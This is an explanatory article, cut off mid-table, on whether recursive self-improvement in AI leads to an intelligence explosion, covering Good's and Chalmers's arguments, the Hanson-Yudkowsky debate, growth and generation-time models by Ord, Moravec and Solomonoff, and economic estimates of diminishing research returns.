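# Can AI Improve Itself Without Limit? Intelligence Explosion, Gradual Progress and Fallibility

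## What the claim of an intelligence explosion says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves very fast because AI systems do the improving. Each system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build one better still. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and each step from a system to its improved successor is a self-improvement loop. Some people expect these loops to cause runaway growth in capability. Others expect progress to stay gradual because research problems get harder, computing power and data run short, and AI systems make mistakes. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades the question wasn't a practical one because no AI system did enough of the work of AI research. AI companies now give their own models a growing share of that work.

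### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good put the argument into three sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Written out as steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
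4. Those machines could design better machines in their turn, and so on down the line.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good wrote down every step except the fourth, which the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), describes as implicit in the passage. It is easy to fill in. If people build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than the best machine people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something better than itself. The new machine is then a better designer than the one that built it, just as that one was a better designer than people, and the reasoning repeats.

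Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described a plainer route to an intelligence explosion. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times as much to reach that of a baby, and spend a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. They would then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A note in the paper defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred in any science, so the claim was about speed and did not require infinite intelligence. Good also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that none exists, and guessed 1978 as the date. Good's view that a ceiling is unlikely matters because nothing in the five steps supports it.

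### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). ("Singularity" has several meanings; Chalmers uses it for an intelligence explosion of Good's kind, whether or not anything goes to infinity.)

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
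3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers gives a loose timetable of centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He makes an exception for "defeaters", which stop intelligent systems from using their capacities. Examples are a war, a ban, and a lack of desire to build a successor.

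Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing to the brain, a machine that evolution produced without foresight. He supports the second by arguing that a method that yields human-level AI, such as machine learning, will probably have room for improvement. The explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on an assumption that Good left unstated and Chalmers makes explicit. This assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it is true, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, which can do the same again. Intelligence would then grow more than a hundredfold by the forty-ninth generation.

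The thesis may be false because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are no better at design. Returns may also diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Chalmers doesn't calculate the total, but with these figures intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it began, however many generations followed.

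Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle but doubts that they would be this severe. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it looks because it compares two people who face the same problems at the same time. The worry is that the problems get harder, since each machine in the line has to improve on a better design than its maker did. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) rejects the argument for an intelligence explosion on this point, holding that it rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Economists can try to measure how quickly research problems get harder.

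### From "better" to "without limit"

Good's steps establish, at most, that each machine can build a better one, with no minimum on how much better. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1 on some scale, and successive loops add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on forever. Every machine is better than its maker, as the fourth step requires, but the gains sum to 1, so capability never exceeds 2. Unbounded growth, which eventually passes every finite level, requires gains that don't shrink so fast.

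The same halving has a very different effect when applied to time. Chalmers describes a machine that takes two years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The successor needs one year to do the same and the next machine six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. That would be singular growth, which passes every finite level before a fixed date. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics rule out continuing this indefinitely, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Proponents expect such a model to describe part of the growth and then stop being accurate.

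None of this refutes Chalmers's conclusion. AI++ lies at a finite level of intelligence, so gains that stop at a ceiling can still reach it if the ceiling is high enough.

### Four claims that come apart

People arguing about self-improving AI often conflate four claims. The first is feedback, meaning that today's AI helps to make tomorrow's. The second is acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict form of this, self-sustaining acceleration, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the technology advances, even though outside inputs such as people and chips stay fixed. The third is unbounded growth. The fourth is infallibility, which means being unable to err on any question in a stated domain.

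Five imaginary cases show how these differ. In the first four, an AI system builds its successor once a year, and every system gets 1% of its answers wrong.

| Case | Feedback? | Acceleration? | Unbounded? | Infallible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capability doubles every year for ever | Yes | No, the percentage rate is steady | Yes | No |
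| Growth of 10, 20, then 40 per cent a year, until a physical limit stops it | Yes | Yes, for a while | No | No |
| Growth of 10, 20, then 40 per cent a year, and so on without end | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A noughts-and-crosses program that looks up each move in a complete and correct table | No | No | No | Yes, within that game |

The fourth system never stops improving, but it still makes mistakes. It answers harder questions every year and gets one in a hundred wrong. A system can therefore be both "unbounded", meaning that its capability has no limit, and "fallible", meaning that it can still give wrong answers. Mistakes can slow or spoil a loop of self-improvement, so the columns may influence one another in practice. But proving that no intelligence can be infallible would not by itself show that capability has a limit, nor would any answer become reliable because capability was proved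 to be unlimited.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish an intelligence explosion from the full automation of research, which people often mistake for one. Even if AI can do everything human researchers do, as well and as cheaply, progress may still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the automated researchers improve. They cite Good's use of the word "unquestionably" as an example of this confusion.

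### How companies build a model, and where AI comes in

Good imagined one machine designing another. The actual process involves a company, a great many chips and a long series of trials.

A current AI model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers or more. To set those numbers in training, a computer feeds the network text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training strengthens the behaviour that people or automatic tests mark as good. The computing power used in training is called training compute, and the text and other examples are called data.

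The algorithms are the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its numbers, and the choice and order of the data. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computing power, a gain that researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026.

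Researchers can't tell from first principles which new methods will work, so they test ideas, usually on smaller models, before committing to a full training run. These trials need their own computing power, called experiment compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists the steps: someone has an idea, designs a test for it, and sets up software to run many trials at once. Researchers then look for bugs and safety problems, and use what worked to train the next model.

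AI can contribute to any of these steps. Ord's earliest example is from 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. In 2022, researchers used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Models now also generate some of the data that other models train on. The largest change is in coding. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. They add that choosing which problems matter remains the bottleneck. According to Fortune (2026), people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge the results, and more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

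In Cunningham and colleagues' diagram of the resulting loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of these two effects, so a shortage of experiment compute or human judgement in one part of the loop can weaken all of it.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

When AI does part of the work and people do the rest, it is hard to tell when recursive self-improvement has begun. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found general agreement that the term refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, but little agreement beyond that. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's *When AI builds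 itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and write that "We are not there yet". The same laboratory in 2026 could therefore meet Karpathy's definition but not Anthropic's, even if everyone agreed on what its models do. Clark has used the term both ways. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes his distinction between a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

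An older sense of the term concerns the system's inner workings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term, tied it to "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that under this definition the system must expand its capacity to improve, so getting better at chess would not count. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, found "self-improvement" used for a model that revises its own draft, a model that trains on its own output, an agent that rewrites its own code and a system that carries out AI research. Nearly all the papers study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, which is improvement against a fixed outside standard. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the way it improves.

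Some definitions specify a mechanism, others the absence of people, and others a result. Cunningham and colleagues stopped using the term in a technical sense. Ord uses it as broadly as possible, including for cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains quickly fizzle out. That broad sense suits the question of whether self-improvement leads to an explosion, because using a definition that includes the explosion would assume the answer. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also vary, though less. Ord uses it for rapidly escalating capability, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time.

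### The debate of 2008

The two sides first debated at length in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts over whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools have always helped to make better tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. No more than three such bursts in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

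The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart's project. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, which his team would use to make better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

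Yudkowsky attributed the difference to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. On this account, human brains took over the world because their output fed back into their work quickly, and Engelbart's project did not because its output fed back slowly. The reply has some force, because a better mouse doesn't improve the brain of the engineer who uses it, whereas a better AI researcher carries out the next round of research itself. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about tools that people use, but much weaker evidence about tools that do the research themselves. The reply doesn't remove the need for Hanson's thousands of small insights, though, since an AI researcher would have to find those too.

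"Gradual" is a slightly misleading label for Hanson's side. In an article from the same year, which Cunningham quotes, Hanson wrote that the world economy, then doubling about every 15 years, might come to double in a week to a month. But Hanson doubted that a small team or a single machine would get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better title for one of Hanson's posts, and that title would also fit much of the exchange.

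Yudkowsky also claimed that a self-improving process should either level off or explode, and that only a very exact law of diminishing returns would produce slow, steady progress instead. Whether steady progress requires such exact conditions depends on how the gain from each round of improvement compares with the one before, and on how long each round takes.

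## When a feedback loop grows without limit, and when it does not

Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving process should either level off or explode is partly a claim about mathematics, and a short equation is enough to test it. Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

Ord starts from this equation, which economists often use to model growth. The left-hand side is the amount A gains per unit of time, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability feeds into further gains. The name "growth exponent" distinguishes Ord's r from the returns parameter, which economists also write as r. The returns parameter compares the returns to research effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

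When the growth exponent is 0, A gains the same amount every year. When it is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it grows, so A grows exponentially. When it is above 1, doubling A more than doubles that speed, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. These times add up to a finite total, so A doubles infinitely many times before a fixed date. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line it never reaches, called a vertical asymptote.

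| Growth exponent | Path of A | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | Twice as long | No |
| 1/2 | Square of time | About 1.4 times as long | No |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | No |
| 1.1 | Hyperbola | About 7 per cent shorter | Yes |
| 2 | Hyperbola | Half as long | Yes |

With a growth exponent of 2, a starting level of 1 and k equal to 1 per year, A reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and 1,000 after 0.999 years, and it passes every finite level before the year ends. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked out how the date of this singularity changes as the exponent falls towards 1. With the same starting level and k, the singularity comes at year 100 for an exponent of 1.01 and at year 1,000 for an exponent of 1.001. It disappears only when the exponent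 reaches exactly 1.

Yudkowsky was partly right, since a steady percentage rate does require a growth exponent of exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge. But every exponent below 1 also gives progress that neither explodes nor levels off. The percentage rate falls each year, yet A eventually passes every finite level. No growth exponent gives a ceiling. Ord attributes this to the form of the equation, not to anything about AI, since other equations with diminishing returns do level off.

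### Where the growth exponent comes from

A model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 links the growth exponent to the returns parameter. In it, the speed of technological progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many get less than twice as much done. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

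If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. If AI does all the research instead, and A measures how efficiently an AI worker uses computing power, then with a fixed stock of chips the number of AI workers is proportional to A. Replacing L with A makes the growth exponent 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. The returns parameter, λ divided by β, exceeds 1 in the same cases. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the growth exponent is 1.1 and the returns parameter is 1.2. Economists have to measure whether λ is in fact larger than β.

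In this model, A is the number of AI workers of a fixed ability, which grows as they become cheaper to run. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound on an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers could also choose to make their successors smarter.

### Faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote

With the equation above, any growth that is faster than exponential is also singular. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. Replace kA^r with any function f(A), so that f(A) is the speed of progress at level A. Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as covering a short distance takes the distance divided by the speed. Adding up these times over every level from the starting point to infinity gives

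t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If this integral is finite, A passes every finite level before time t* and growth is singular. If it is infinite, there is no finite time by which A has passed every level. Singular growth also requires the speed to stay above zero at every level, since otherwise A stalls.

If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n of a year. The doublings get shorter, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows past every finite number, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take infinitely long. After ten years A would have more than 6,600 digits but would still be finite. If f(A) were A² instead, A would pass every finite level within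 six months of the same start.

The gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow here. Moravec found that squaring the log factor is enough to bring the singularity back. Ord adds that A log A log(log A), and longer products of the same kind, still do not produce a singularity.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) grew out of an earlier model of computers that speed up their own improvement. It lets W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computing power, and assumes that each addition to W multiplies V. If people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, the regular doubling known as Moore's law. If computers add to W at a rate proportional to V, there is a singularity, meaning that V becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec thought the assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and kept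 weakening it. The singularity disappeared when V rose only in proportion to W, but reappeared when V rose as the square of W. Moravec had expected growth to stay finite in the intermediate cases.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word "singularity", thought a vertical asymptote unlikely. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred A log A to powers above 1 because it avoids one, and believed that doubly exponential growth was already visible in long-run data. He argued that A researchers might each contribute in proportion to log A if each benefited slightly from the others' work. He objected to anything faster because nobody could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he explained that "singularity" is a metaphor taken from the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard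 to see past but where nothing is infinite.

The objection counts against Kurzweil's own formula nearly as much as against Moravec's, because a finite world has no room for a quantity with 6,600 digits either. Both equations must fail at some point. Kurzweil and Moravec differed over how a process behaves before it fails, but both equations leave out a more important fact about that behavior, which is that improvements take time to feed back into the process.

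### Improvement in steps

In a differential equation, the smallest gain in A immediately speeds up the next gain, but in AI development a company has to finish building a better system before that system can help with anything. Ord compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. A continuous equation describes steps that short well enough, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

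The generation time is the length of one loop. If it is always one year, only finitely many loops finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A is finite on that date. The same is true if generation times vary but never drop below some minimum. Adding A² to A every year, for example, gives only doubly exponential growth, whereas the continuous version would become infinite in a finite time.

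Singular growth is still possible if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. By Ord's theorem, growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary for singular growth, in which A passes every level before a single fixed date. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish by any date, so A is finite on every date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many loops there are. Together, the conditions are also sufficient. Because the gains add up to infinity, finitely many loops are enough to pass any given level, and because the generation times have a finite total, those loops finish before a date that is the same for every level.

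Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, which has odd consequences in two of Ord's examples. In the first, A is multiplied by 2^A in every loop, and the generation times are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Those times add up to infinity, so growth isn't singular. Yet if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four loops, which take just over two years. In the second, A gains only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while the nth generation time is 1/n^1.01 years, slightly shorter than in the first example. These times add up to about 100.6 years, so growth is singular, but after 90 years A has risen by only about 225. "Singular" describes what happens in the limit, so a singular process can be far slower than a non-singular one over any period people would observe.

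Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which AI researchers quote much more often. If each loop takes exactly one year and successive loops multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time within each loop falls from 1 year to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Growth at one loop a year can't produce a singularity, even if this pattern continues, because A is still finite after any number of years. A doubling time that shrinks to zero therefore shows only that growth is faster than exponential.

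A different model, in Burtsev's (2026) *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, supports the emphasis on delay. It borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology to compare how strongly a gain in AI capability feeds back into research with how quickly research is getting harder. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. The model also includes a delay before an improvement feeds back through a successor system. More chips and researchers let a company do more work per month, which brings the growth of these gains closer to a maximum speed, but only a shorter delay raises that maximum. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, a small gain can at best double every six months.

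### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, gave an early example of shrinking generation times. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems take over the work of speeding up computers. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI systems run on those computers, so each doubling halves the time they need for the next one. The times form the same series as in Chalmers's example of a machine that builds faster successors, and add up to four years. The gains have no limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold and growth is singular.

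*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. Money spent each year on AI hardware enlarges that community. If a year's spending buys a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the money, they reach it after 4.6 years, and with a tenth of the money, after 21.5. Solomonoff remarked that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and concluded from the model only that the community might grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

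In the simplified version, growth stays finite if each loop has a minimum duration. Suppose no loop can take less than 0.1 years, or about five weeks, because researchers still have to run tests and build things. The first five doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years, for a total of 3.875 years. The sixth would have taken 0.0625 years, but with the minimum, it and every later doubling take 0.1 years. At the end of year 4, when the ideal process has gone to infinity, this one has doubled six times, to 64 times its starting level. By the end of year 5 it has doubled 16 times, a factor of about 65,000. After that it grows about a thousandfold every year.

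This growth is vast but finite, and it depends heavily on the floor, the shortest time a doubling can take. With a floor of half a year, computing speed has grown 64-fold by the end of year 5. With a floor of 0.01 years, or under four days, it has doubled 109 times, growing by a factor with 33 digits. Both processes are exponential once they reach their floors, so they belong to the same mathematical class, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to anyone living through one.

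Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and memory, in seconds. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise ranks the software loop as the shortest and the chip-production loop, which requires new factories, as the longest. Each short loop changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while the model inside stays the same will probably run out of improvements soon. This argument rests on plausibility and doesn't establish a minimum generation time, which is one reason to ask companies to report theirs.

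Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular occurs only in a narrow range of cases in the continuous equations, but in the stepwise ones it occurs whenever the gains rise more than proportionally with A and the generation time cannot fall below some minimum. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction and reserves "singularity" for a capability that goes to infinity in finite time.

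### The choice of measure

All of this treats A as a number, but there is no agreed way to put a number on intelligence. In chess, for example, a player's Elo rating is, apart from some constants, the logarithm of a quantity called strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, so their strength has risen roughly exponentially. It isn't clear which measure is more natural.

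So whether progress is "faster than exponential" can depend on the scale used to measure it. A singularity is more robust. Switching between a quantity and its logarithm changes the shape of the curve but not the date of the singularity, because if either one grows past every finite level by some date, the other does too.

This robustness fails when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. For example, an AI system might make an error in one task out of 10, later in one out of 100, and then in one out of 1,000. The average time between its failures rises tenfold at each stage, while its accuracy rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent. If the errors stop altogether on some date, the time between failures becomes infinite, but the accuracy only reaches 100 per cent. This is possible, and the system may still be bad at everything else.

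Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when they use a different coordinate system. The standard example is the event horizon of a black hole, which Kurzweil uses as a metaphor. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained an infinity at the horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates.

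Ord applies the point to METR's time horizon, a popular measure of progress based on how long the tasks an AI system can reliably complete would take a person. It behaves somewhat like a time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks METR tests, and a system could achieve that while lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning. Efficiency has a similar weakness. With unlimited effective computing power, an AI system might solve every problem whose answer can be checked automatically and still do poorly on other problems. A vertical asymptote on a chart of AI progress would therefore mean very little without an explanation of what the vertical axis measures. Measures of duration are also unlikely to drive an explosion, since a longer time between failures doesn't by itself shorten the next loop.

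### Why a trend cannot settle the question

Even with the right measure, nobody could tell from a stretch of data whether growth will be singular. That depends on how the system grows at every level up to infinity, and the data cover only the levels it has already passed through. Faster growth later can offset slow growth in one range, and slower growth later can offset fast growth.

Suppose two processes both start at 100 and grow at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year. One has the form A log A, and the other has a growth exponent of 1.15. The first reaches 10,000 after about 6.4 years and the second after about 6.6. By then both growth rates have doubled, and at any given level in between they differ by no more than about 6 per cent. Measurements of AI capability are so rough that no one could tell the two processes apart. Yet the second goes to infinity a little over 13 years from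 the start, when the first has reached about 300 million and will remain finite at every later time.

Rising growth rates don't prove that capability will become infinite in a finite time either. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the rate kept climbing by ten points a month, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite at every date. The same would be true if the rate doubled each month, from 10 to 20 to 40 per cent.

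A famous historical trend that pointed to infinite growth at a finite date has just ended. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster instead of slower. They fitted that idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found a growth exponent of about 2, with a typical error of 7 per cent. The curve went to infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and their title gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the population figures available in his time.

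On the predicted day, Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the world population was just past 8 billion. The formula implies about 18 billion ten years earlier. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, and the biologist Joel Cohen said it left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. A later fit suggests that the single curve was also too simple for the past. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population first grew exponentially, then gradually faster than that, with a further acceleration around 1700.

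The prediction failed because two millennia of population figures contained no trace of a force that became decisive only when people grew rich enough to plan their families. Neither a shortage of data nor a badly fitted curve was to blame. A chart of AI progress covers only a few years, so it could miss such a force too. Still, the fitted curve was useful for three decades after publication, and most proponents of singular models ask for no more than that.

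Ord concludes that a measured growth exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is some evidence against it, but that researchers should also look at how the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall. Burtsev adds that speed alone is a poor guide, because a laboratory with enough people and chips can progress fast even with a reproduction number below 1. A loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

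An auditor who examines one company at a time can also miss amplification, because gains spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. Neither would sustain amplification alone, but in Burtsev's model the pair has a joint reproduction number of 1.1, so small gains grow as they circulate. This is a mathematical version of Hanson's suggestion that improvement happens across a whole community of builders.

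### How an explosion would run out

If generation times have a floor and capability has a ceiling, an explosion passes through several phases. Ord sketches them as follows:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and generation times fall towards machine speeds. The growth rate itself keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.
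3. Generation times reach their floor. Capability grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability nears a ceiling of some kind, growth slows, and the curve flattens.

The last two phases together form an S-curve, for which the standard equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the second term is negligible and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the second term cancels the first and growth stops. Singular equations might describe the second phase well and then fail, first because the loop can't get any shorter and later because capability can't get much higher. The ceiling could come from physics, the type of hardware or algorithm, or missing data, and it may be far below the greatest intelligence possible.

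The third phase assumes that each loop multiplies capability by the same factor. If each loop instead adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the loops reach their minimum length, and if the gains shrink fast enough, progress stalls before it nears any ceiling. Ord finds the constant factor quite plausible but doesn't derive it. If the assumption holds, Yudkowsky's dilemma weakens further, because growth becomes steadily exponential once the loops stop getting shorter, without needing an exact balance of returns over time.

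Self-improvement could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI only sped up research tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did at the old human pace.

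## Whether each advance in AI makes the next one easier or harder

An AI system that is better at research than its predecessor also has a harder job, because its predecessor has already made the easier improvements. The Jones model weighs these two effects against each other. Economists usually fit it to data in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the technology, E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find.

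When AI supplies all the effort on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles E. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but new ideas are also harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Each doubling takes less time than the last if the returns parameter r = λ/β exceeds 1.

The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 4 months and β is 0.5.

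| λ | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 months | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.3 months | 7.5 months | 56 months |

These cases look similar at first. Three doublings take about 11 months with λ at 0.6 and 13 with λ at 0.4, a difference probably too small to detect with rough measurements. But just before month 60, efficiency in the equation goes to infinity with λ at 0.6, while with λ at 0.4 it is only partway through its eleventh doubling.

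The returns parameter is also roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Economists can therefore estimate it from the past work of human researchers, if they assume that AI researchers will run into diminishing returns in the same way.

### Ideas in the wider economy

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research output with research effort in the US economy and in several industries. Their measure of output for the whole economy was total factor productivity, the amount produced from a given quantity of labour and capital. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27, and Bloom's team put it at 0.32. If AI research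 had similar returns, and researchers didn't duplicate each other's work, each doubling would take over four times as long as the one before, and progress would stall almost at once.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the same data to a version of the Jones model that allows for random ups and downs, and got an r of about 0.25. But productivity and the number of researchers both rose so smoothly that it was almost impossible to separate λ from β. For separating them, the 67 years of data gave about as much information as three independent observations. A statistical test couldn't even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity, so although most people would believe it had some effect, they need other reasons to believe it.

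### Chess engines and other software

Software is closer to AI research than the whole US economy is. The best data Erdil and colleagues found come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play as much. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are also compatible with a value slightly above 1.

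The result for Stockfish also depends heavily on the method. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so dividing the first rate by the second would give an r of 2.4, which implies a strong acceleration. But this shortcut is reliable only if growth has settled into a steady pace, and the more careful estimate suggests that a slowdown is probable. Even that estimate could be wrong if developers ran more tests when the program already looked easy to improve.

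For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers in the field. They started with possible values for r from about 0.03 to 37.5 and used each field's rate to narrow that range.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
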